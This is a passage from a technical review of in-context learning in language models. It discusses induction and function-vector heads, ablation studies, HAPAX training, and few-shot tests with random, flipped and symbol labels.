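| Heads and score change together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
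| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models as stronger than the evidence that they account for most of it. For the first claim, the paper identifies particular heads at work and a mechanism that ought to help. These ratings seem fair, as long as "in-context learning" means the difference in loss between early and late tokens.

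### Fuzzy matching

Literal repetition can't explain how a model translates or sorts words into categories, but the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues suggest for large models might. In fuzzy matching, A makes B more likely if something similar to A came before something similar to B earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters.

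| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Given the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next. The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the label depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to earlier labels for the same category. With four equally likely categories, attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would have put only about a quarter there.

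These examples are hand-picked, and the translation head is not a clear case of an induction head. On random tokens, it attends where an induction head should, but its copying score is low. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process its output before it becomes a translation.

Later work distinguished more clearly between heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words or names. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for the second kind. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and a prompt repeats the word. They took a head's output just before the model read the repeated "w" and inserted it into a prompt where "waxwing" had not appeared earlier. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called these heads concept induction heads and found little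 overlap with the heads that copy the next token.

In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left its copying of nonsense tokens intact. Disabling the token heads impaired copying but left the other tasks intact. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

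The division between token heads and concept heads isn't perfect. One of Llama's strongest token-copying heads also attended to the ends of words, as concept heads do, and the results of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so the two kinds may share an origin.

Anthropic's models also show both kinds of matching. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended at a later "Aunt Mary". The heads that led it to "Sue" matched on the token after "Mary" and, independently, on the name of an aunt or uncle. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in the same model that matches by rhyme. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes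 another line break, so it copies literally and is fuzzy only in where it attends.

Luger and colleagues note that a score based on exact token matches doesn't track fuzzy matching. Some literal induction heads, which score high, also do fuzzy matching, but a low score doesn't rule it out. Feucht and colleagues' ablations are strong evidence that translation relies largely on other heads. Evidence that literal induction heads produce the token-loss difference is therefore not evidence that they produce translation.

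### Whether copying counts as learning

Induction is arguably a form of learning because the weights contain the rule but not the answer, so different examples lead to different predictions. Olsson and colleagues compare induction to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, a standard machine learning method that answers a new query by finding the most similar stored example. Such algorithms usually improve with more data, although they never fit a formula to it.

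Induction can also use more than one match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can estimate probabilities from several earlier occurrences and assign some probability to outcomes it hasn't seen. Suppose "velvet" has been followed by 2 three times and by 5 once, and there are ten possible labels. Strict counting gives 2 a probability of 0.75 and any unseen label zero. Adding 0.1 to every count gives 2 a probability of 3.1/5 = 0.62, and each unseen label 0.02. The circuit can supply these extra counts by giving a fixed amount of attention to the start-of-text token. The proof shows what the circuit can compute, but a given trained head may do something simpler.

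The argument against is that the learning happened in training and the head is only retrieving. Training has already fixed the rule "repeat what followed last time", and the context only supplies entries to look up. Even fuzzy matching can handle a new word only because the model learned in training which things are similar.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is mostly about what counts as "learning". Estimating probabilities from examples is learning in the ordinary statistical sense, so it seems too strict to exclude induction. But induction falls short of task learning. If a prompt pairs 3 with 7 and 10 with 21, and then gives 4 without a label, a head that copies the label of the nearest number will answer 7, while a model that has inferred the rule "double it and add one" will answer 9.

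## Studies that apply several measures to the same models

If copying produces most of the token-loss difference, a change to the model could alter that difference without altering few-shot accuracy, or the reverse. Three studies tested this by taking both measurements on the same models, and the two measures diverged in all three.

### Heads that carry a task

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head is an attention head whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, wide:", for example, the task is to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for finding these heads.

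1. Run the model on many correct prompts for this task and average the head's output at the last token. The words differ between prompts, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Shuffle the labels, for example to "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, wide:", and note the probability that the model gives to the right answer, "narrow".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace this one head's output with the average from step 1. The function-vector score is the change in probability:

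score = p(narrow | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(narrow | shuffled prompt)

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's score on this prompt is 0.06. Yin and Steinhardt put ten examples in each prompt. They averaged the score over 100 prompts per task, then over tasks.

Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get one vector for each task, the function vector. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of the 448 heads. When they inserted the vector into prompts without examples, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model got right when it had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55.2% of the time with the vector, up from 1.5% without it.

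This looks more like task recognition than task learning. One vector can hardly contain the opposites of thousands of words, so the weights must supply them, and Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it. Even with shuffled labels and no inserted vector, GPT-J answered 39.1% of queries correctly, presumably because it could often infer the task from the words alone. However, nearly all the tasks were familiar, such as translating words or naming capitals, so the results can't show whether the same heads would also carry a rule that the model had to learn from the examples.

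### Separating two correlated kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt first checked whether the two scores pick out different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. If disabling the strongest induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, the drop could therefore come from the loss of induction or of the function-vector mechanism.

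That problem affected their own first ablations. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero, because zeros can put a model in a state it never normally reaches. Disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but disabling induction heads also reduced it more than disabling random heads. As they disabled more heads, the effects of disabling the two types became more similar, and the two groups had more heads in common.

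They then repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion, which skips any head in the top 2% for the other type. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. To disable 100 heads by induction score, they would go down the induction ranking, skipping the top 20 function-vector heads, until they had 100. They ablated function-vector heads the same way, skipping the top induction heads.

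With exclusion, disabling induction heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads did, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. This gap grew with model size, from about zero in the smallest model. In models above 345 million parameters, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though less so as models grew. In the smallest models, disabling either kind had no clear effect on the token-loss difference beyond that of disabling random heads.

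How the researchers chose the heads partly explains this pattern. The function-vector score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts. The induction score comes from repeated random tokens, and repetition is common in the ordinary text on which they measured the token-loss difference. So each kind of head matters more for the measure that resembles its selection test. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by testing few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select heads, but they didn't remove it, because the new tasks were of a similar kind. Still, if both measures reflected a single ability, it would be hard to explain why each depends more on a different set of heads.

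Exclusion also does not establish what the heads that score high on both measures do. Yin and Steinhardt infer that these heads help few-shot accuracy through their function-vector behaviour. The experiment shows only that large models can perform few-shot tasks without the heads that score high only on induction. A head that scores high on both might still need to match and copy to convey the task.

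Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found a larger role for induction heads. They trained some models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others on the same kind of text with short repeated sequences of random tokens mixed in. The repeated sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers at the two smaller model sizes, but didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. Disabling the top induction heads in each layer of that model lowered its score on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function-vector heads, however, so some of the disabled induction heads may well have been function-vector heads too.

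Backup heads can also make an ablation look harmless. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling a model's five strongest induction heads removed as much as 63.7% of its gain from repetition, but only 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. Backup heads are less likely to explain Yin and Steinhardt's result, because their experiments disabled up to a fifth of all heads.

They also tracked heads through training in the seven Pythia models, which have public copies saved at different stages of training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and then lost them, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

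Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but this fits poorly with their finding that function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal. The stepping-stone idea remains a conjecture, because an induction head can become a function-vector head without induction having been necessary for the change. Testing it requires preventing induction heads from forming and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop.

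### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues came close to running that test with the model they trained without the loss on copyable tokens. They named the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. In "the red kite chased the red fox", HAPAX ignores the loss on the second "red", because "the red" has occurred before. It still counts the loss on "fox", where copying would wrongly predict "kite". The ignored tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

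The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing a repeated random sequence. Among tasks where the answer is a word in the query, it also did worse on all but one of those with a statistically significant difference. For example, when asked to choose the first of three words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

On 34 tasks that require a new answer instead of a word from the query, the two models were nearly equal, with average accuracies of 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for HAPAX. This average hides large differences in both directions. Of the 22 tasks with significant differences, HAPAX was better on 13 and worse on nine. All of the prompts had five examples. Şahin and colleagues also ran a control in which none of the examples had the same answer as the query:

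| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, control | HAPAX, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Capitalize a whole word | 78.2% | 59.0% | 78.2% | 59.0% |
| Person to instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| News topic | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
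| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Average of all 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The largest losses were on tasks with few possible labels. There are only four instrument labels, for example, so the right one is often among the five examples in the prompt. A model can get a decent score by repeating those labels, whether or not it has connected them with the query. In the control, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with significant differences.

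The control puts models at a disadvantage on classification tasks, though. A review is either positive or negative, so if the right answer is "positive", all five examples must say "negative". A model that reasonably inferred that the answer is always "negative" would score zero. The ordinary model scored 2.7% on sentiment, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is good evidence that it copies labels, but it doesn't show that the model can't tell a good review from a bad one. Translation and changes of word form are fairer tests, because their answers seldom recur and the control hardly alters the scores. On these tasks, including synonyms and opposites, all eight significant differences favoured HAPAX.

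Results were similar for a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the ordinary model averaged 23.0% and HAPAX averaged 25.2%. Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and few-shot accuracy depended on them. This counts against the view that a model needs the usual burst of induction heads before it can develop function-vector heads. A weaker version of that view remains possible because HAPAX reduces copying without eliminating it.

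A stricter version of the training also ignored tokens that were only similar to a repeat, which removed the loss on 52.5% of tokens instead of 31.7%. Copying fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, although translation improved. Because this model had lost more than half of its training signal, it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from reduced copying.

The token-loss difference gave very different results. In two further training runs, it peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 in the ordinary model and then stayed at about 0.42. In the HAPAX model, it remained near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. Both models scored below 3% on the few-shot control until step 3,000, after which they improved together. The ordinary model's token-loss difference had therefore stopped rising before either model could do the tasks, and it stayed flat while both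 learned them, as the HAPAX model's fell.

Repetition helps explain the negative values. A token at position 500 is more often a copy of earlier text than a token at position 50, because more text precedes it, and HAPAX did not train the model to predict copies. When Şahin and colleagues used only cases in which neither token could be copied, the two models no longer differed significantly. Common pairs such as "of the" have probably already occurred by position 500, so the tokens left there are likely to be more unusual than those left at position 50. The comparison therefore probably understates the benefit of context, but it does so for both models alike.

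Copying could lower the average loss substantially even if the model improved on fewer than a third of tokens. If copying lowered the loss by 1.2 nats (an assumed value) on 31.7% of tokens and did nothing for the rest, the average loss would fall by 0.317 × 1.2 = 0.38 nats. The token-loss difference would rise by less than this if copying already helped at position 50.

### A larger gain from a worse predictor

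In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues varied the arrangement of layers instead of the training loss, comparing three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard model has 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The depth-grown model began with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly duplicated the middle four until it had 36, training each copy's weights separately. The looped model has 28 different layers but runs eight of them twice, so each token still passes through 36 layers.

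To smooth the token-loss difference, Kapl and colleagues averaged the losses at positions 40 to 60 and at positions 490 to 510. The looped model had a higher token-loss difference than the standard model, but its predictions were worse throughout the 4,096-token context. Its difference was higher because it was further behind the standard model at token 50 than at token 500. The depth-grown model also had a higher token-loss difference and began worse than the standard model, but it caught up at around token 1,000 and predicted better after that.

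*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that the difference in loss between two token positions isolates the gain from extra context, because subtraction removes factors such as general competence. The looped model is a counterexample, because its weakness differed between the two positions and subtraction did not remove it.

During training, few-shot scores on 19 tasks also rose in all three models while the token-loss difference fell, because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. Choosing the checkpoints with the largest token-loss difference would therefore have tended to select those that were worse at few-shot tasks.

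The ranking of the three models also varied between few-shot tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the depth-grown and looped models both beat the standard one at every number of examples from zero to eight. The depth-grown model's lead widened to about 7%, but by eight examples the standard model had almost caught up with the looped one. On nine multiple-choice benchmarks with five examples each, the averages were 62.9% for the depth-grown model, 61.3% for the standard one and 60.5% for the looped one. The looped model gained more from context in ordinary text, but it beat the standard model on only some few-shot tasks.

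Kapl and colleagues also repeated the ablations with exclusion. In all three models, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But ablating a larger share of the induction heads also lowered few-shot scores, more so in the depth-grown and looped models than in the standard one. This is evidence against a strict division in which function-vector heads handle tasks and induction heads handle later tokens.

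Greater reliance on induction heads didn't always come with higher induction scores. By the end of training, the looped model's top induction heads scored about the same as the standard model's. The depth-grown model's scores were higher, probably because its layers were duplicated during growth. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer network.

Kapl and colleagues then measured the damage from ablation at each position, with 9% of heads disabled. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads did less harm at first, but the harm grew with position. Some made-up numbers show what this does to the token-loss difference:

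| Heads disabled | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The last column suggests that only the induction heads matter, but removing the function-vector heads harms predictions more at both positions. As in this example, function-vector heads in the standard model remained more important than induction heads even late in the text. A head that helps equally at every position doesn't affect the token-loss difference, however much it helps, so Yin and Steinhardt's finding about that difference doesn't imply that predictions at token 500 depend mainly on induction heads.

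The three language models come from one training run each, so chance may account for some of the smaller gaps between them. Kapl and colleagues provide better evidence from small transformers that they trained four or eight times. These models saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. When each character always had the same label, a model could either find the label in the context or memorize it in its weights. The use of context tends to fade over long training, but it faded less in the depth-grown and looped models than in a standard model of the same depth. They were worse, however, at recalling labels from their weights. When the labels changed with every sequence, so memorizing them didn't help, the depth-grown and looped models learned to use the context sooner. They also predicted unfamiliar formal languages better. Reusing layers seems to encourage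 the use of context, though the token-loss difference alone would have been poor evidence for this.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

When one change to a model moves two measures in opposite directions, they can't both be measuring a single ability. In the clearest case, HAPAX removed nearly all of the usual token-loss difference while average few-shot accuracy hardly changed. The token-loss difference is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn a task from a few examples. This result doesn't settle which measure captures "real" in-context learning, and both do if the term covers any improvement in prediction that comes from context.

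Two measures may also disagree because one of them is flawed, not because they measure separate abilities. The looped model's high token-loss difference is partly due to its high loss on early tokens, and the ordinary model's sentiment score is partly due to labels it could copy from the prompt. Researchers can catch these problems by reporting early and late losses separately and by checking whether the answer is already in the prompt.

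Two measures can rise together simply because many abilities improve during training, so their agreement is limited evidence of a closer connection. Few-shot accuracy and induction scores began to rise together in the Pythia models, but HAPAX later showed that few-shot accuracy can rise without the usual burst of induction heads. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures have different flaws, and when an intervention on one proposed mechanism changes both.

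Even if these measures agreed completely, they would not distinguish retrieval from optimization-like adaptation. A model that could only copy from its context and recognize familiar tasks could have a high token-loss difference, strong induction and function-vector heads, and good accuracy on capitals, translations and past tenses. To find out whether a model is learning the relation between inputs and labels, an experimenter has to change that relation and check whether the model's answers change to match.

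## Few-shot tests with random, flipped or meaningless labels

The plainest few-shot measure is the few-shot gain:

gain = accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, with only an instruction, 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with several. They also found that, across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than accuracy without examples did, which they took to mean that larger models are better at in-context learning.

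Few-shot examples can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't learn from them how inputs relate to answers. For instance, a model asked about a film review might write "The reviewer enjoyed it" when the marking program accepts only "positive". A single example would fix that by showing the expected format, even if its label were wrong.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) measured some of these other contributions in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. When they replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores fell by 3–16 points in three of four set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5–16 points if the model had to predict the label from the input. If the model instead rated how well each label predicted the input, scores fell by at most 2 points, presumably because it no longer had to produce a label.

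Models seem to learn from the examples which answers are allowed. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models descriptions of animals, each labelled with one of five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", and then a description of a dog. Four models put 42–67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". I read this only as evidence of how strongly examples fix the set of answers. Liu argues that it also conflicts with the idea that models infer a plausible task from the examples, but a person who had seen eight nonsense answers would be unlikely to expect the ninth to be "dog" either.

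### Three ways to change the labels

To find out whether a model uses the pairing of inputs with labels, researchers keep the example inputs and change the labels.

With random labels, each example gets a label drawn at random from the usual set. The prompt still shows the format, the topic and the possible answers, but the pairing of inputs with labels carries no information. If the model scores above chance, it must be using what it learned in training, so this is the usual test of task recognition.

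The usual test of task learning replaces the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as K for "positive" and Q for "negative" in every example. Because the symbols' meanings are unrelated to the inputs, the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of input.

Flipped-label tests swap "positive" and "negative" in every example. The examples then contradict what the model learned in training, so the result shows whether the context can override that prior knowledge.

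Here are some invented results for a model that sorts reviews, half of which are positive:

| Labels in the examples | Answers that match the true sentiment |
|---|---|
| No examples | 70% |
| Correct | 90% |
| Random | 80% |
| K for positive, Q for negative | 85%, counting K as positive |
| Flipped | 40% |

The few-shot gain is 20 points. Random labels provide 10 of them, which must come from the format, the topic and the set of labels. The other 10 depend on correct pairing. With symbols as labels, the model beats chance by 35 points, so it can learn a good deal from the pairing when the labels have no meaning of their own. With flipped labels, 60% of its answers follow the reversal. We would expect about 85% if the model treated "positive" and "negative" as symbols, so prior knowledge seems to lower that rate by 25 points.

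The gains from recognition and learning can't be added together, because the two abilities overlap. Recognition beats chance by 30 points and learning by 35, and adding both to 50% would give an accuracy of 115%. Out of 100 reviews, the model can get 80 right by recognition and 85 by learning, so there are at least 65 it can get right by either ability alone. This overlap is also why correct labels beat random ones by only 10 points, although the model can learn much more than that from the pairing of reviews and labels.

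A model that learns from random labels will pick up accidental patterns, and may then score lower than it would through recognition alone. The random-label score therefore isolates recognition only if the model ignores how inputs and labels are paired.

### How the early results fit together

Min and colleagues' main finding was that replacing the correct labels in few-shot examples with random ones hardly lowered performance. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by 0–5 points in nearly all cases, and by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even making every label wrong preserved at least 92% of the few-shot gain in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points. They concluded that the models identified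 the task mostly without using the pairing of inputs with labels.

However, several of the models did no better than chance on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not have lowered their accuracy much there.

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and symbol labels on 16 classification datasets, varying the number of examples and using models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They reassigned the symbols for every prompt because even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative".

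Even the smallest models scored above chance with random labels, and the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew or prompts got longer, whereas accuracy with symbols rose with both model size and prompt length. Small models did about equally badly with symbols however many examples they had, but the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with symbols as with correct ordinary labels. The improvement with symbols was steeper for sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

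The largest models did better with symbols than with random labels, even though the symbol prompts also left out the wording that described the task. That disadvantage makes the result more convincing. The flat line for random labels is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues take it to mean that recognition doesn't improve with scale, but a larger model could be both better at recognizing the task and more easily misled by bad labels, and the two effects would cancel.

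Flipped labels gave the most striking differences between models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used 16 examples per label and scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy below 50% means the model was following the flipped labels. On average, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that small models ignore flipped labels and that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

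Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning a new labelling but even more reliant on the ordinary meanings of words. With flipped labels, the original models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. The tuned versions scored higher when the labels were meaningless symbols, by 9.6 points at the smallest size.

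Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed both the claim that labels hardly matter and the claim that large models can override their priors. They measured the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to each label, for every number of examples that fit in the context.

Accuracy can hide a large change in probability. If random labels lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer still counts as correct, but the loss rises by ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 nats. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, random labels lowered the average log likelihood of Llama-2-70B's answers by 0.51, which in natural logarithms means dividing the typical probability of the right label by about 1.7. Random labels almost always made models significantly worse at tasks they could do with correct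 labels. The effects also grew with model size and the number of examples, which helps explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect with 16 examples and mostly smaller models. This growth also supports the suspicion that random labels understate recognition in large models.

With flipped labels, Kossen and colleagues scored answers against the flipped labels, whereas Wei and colleagues scored them against the original ones. Large models did significantly better than chance, so they had learned the flipped labels to some extent. But they remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the context was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but later made no difference. The models learned arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, and it didn't matter which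 letter went with which class.

The two studies disagree mainly about what should count as overriding, and less about the facts. Wei and colleagues asked whether most answers follow the flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues asked whether enough examples would make the model as confident in the flipped labels as in the normal ones. A model can meet the first standard without meeting the second. I find the second rather strict, because even a good learner might suspect that flipped labels are a mistake. But such a learner should grow more confident in them as it sees more examples, and these models' confidence stopped growing.

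Wang and colleagues used the same label tests to follow recognition and learning during training. They compared up to 17 saved copies of each model and counted a case of competition whenever random-label accuracy and symbol accuracy moved in opposite directions by more than one point each. The intensity was

intensity = fall in one accuracy / rise in the other

If random-label accuracy rises by 2 points while symbol accuracy falls by 3, the intensity is 1.5. Average intensity correlated at −0.59 with final few-shot accuracy and was mostly lower in larger Pythia models.

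This suggests, but not strongly, that the abilities interfere with each other. Some models showed competition in more than half of the intervals, but two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The study covered 11 models at most, too few to rule out chance for a correlation of that size. And in the two models examined most closely, few-shot accuracy rose during competition 78% of the time in one and 57% in the other.

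### Do newer models behave differently?

Small models still resist flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1–12 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned, with up to eight examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples include these:

| Dataset | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
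| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| AG News (topic) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

Accuracy is measured against the true labels. On the sentiment datasets, the model followed the flipped examples about half the time, which is far from a successful reversal, but if it had ignored them, its accuracy would have stayed above 90%. One flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5–10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so longer prompts might have pushed it well below 50%. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment, so the model had to disregard that instruction to follow the examples.

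The gain over using no examples can be misleading. In the last row, flipped examples raised accuracy on QQP by 31 points even though their labels were the opposite of the correct ones, so the gain can't have come from learning the correct pairing of inputs and labels.

Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero and treats it as the central evidence that these models can't adopt reversed meanings. But the measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and those labels always differ, so any model would score zero.

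*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a more positive result. Its models included some with a little over a billion parameters that replace some or all of their attention layers with another mechanism. All the models learned flipped labels on tasks that required understanding a given text, and all improved in much the same way as the number of examples grew. Such learning doesn't require a complete reversal, so the result is partly compatible with Krishna Kumar's, but the difference suggests that the choice of task and prompt matters a lot. On a reasoning task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone worked very poorly with flipped answers, while fine-tuning, which changes the weights, worked much better.

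Even correctly labeled examples don't always improve accuracy in recent models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested mostly instruction-tuned models from several generations, up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. They edited some of the 32 example sentences, for instance changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise, and updated the labels so that every example remained correct. They told the models in every prompt that the task was sentiment analysis, but accuracy on ordinary sentences still fell as the share of edited examples rose, sometimes below the accuracy with no examples.

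Qiu and colleagues suggest that the many negated sentences make reversal look like part of the rule. If so, the model did worse because it learned something from its examples that didn't apply to the queries. A negative gain therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing.

These results may not extend to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Krishna Kumar took the first word of the reply as the answer, and Liu compared the probabilities of single tokens. A reasoning model could note that the labels are reversed, work out the ordinary answer and then swap it. That might make flipped labels much easier, but the test would then measure whether the model can spot a rule and follow it as an instruction. Lepori and colleagues found that the best reasoning models couldn't reliably exploit novel patterns, which is a reason not to assume success, but their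 tests were not about flipped labels.

### Memorized data and selected prompts

Most of these studies use public datasets, which a model may have seen in training. Examples from such a dataset might help by triggering recall of other items in it. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-4 on four datasets. They split items in two, gave the model the first part of one, and checked whether it could reproduce the rest exactly or nearly exactly. The prompt also contained up to 200 other items, with both parts shown.

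When the prompt contained no other items and didn't name the dataset, GPT-4 reproduced 11–16.5% of the items. It reproduced 18–63.5% with 25 or 50 other items in the prompt, and 24–75% with 100 or 200. Removing the labels made little difference on most datasets, so GPT-4 reproduced the memorized items mainly because of the examples' text.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model answers correctly whenever it remembers an item and gets 65% of the others right. If examples raise the share of remembered items from 15% to 50%, accuracy rises from about 70% to 82.5%, although the model is no better at the task itself.

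It is less clear how much of the actual gain this explains. Across prompts of different lengths, few-shot accuracy and memorization had correlations of 0.88 to 1.00 on three of the datasets and −0.30 on the fourth. But each correlation rests on only five prompt lengths, and two quantities that both rise with length will correlate whether or not one causes the other. GPT-4 was also more accurate on memorized items than on the rest, but this was true even without examples, and memorized items may be easier. The model may also reproduce an item's text without remembering its label.

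Symbol labels give some protection against memorized test data. A model that has memorized a review's label as "positive" can't use it until it infers from the examples that K stands for positive. After that, it could still label the review from memory rather than from its content.

The choice of prompt can also inflate a score. Suppose a researcher tries many sets of examples on the same few queries and reports the score of the best. Some of that score is luck. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, prove that when someone picks the best of M prompts on k queries, the expected inflation in accuracy is at most

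√(ln M / 2k)

For 64 prompts and 16 queries, the worst-case inflation is 36 percentage points. The actual inflation was much smaller in a test of 64 prompt recipes on sorting bank customers' questions, where the recipes differed in their instructions and in how they selected and arranged the examples. With 16 queries, the winning recipe looked 5.7 points better than it was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.2 points better for GPT-4.1-mini. With 256 queries, the inflation was 1 point or less.

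An error of 5 points is larger than most of the random-label effects that Min and colleagues found. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh queries corrects this. Selecting different examples for each query can improve real performance, and Li and Long don't object to it. But if the selection favours examples that resemble the query, the model is also more likely to answer correctly by copying their labels.

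### What following a new labelling rules out

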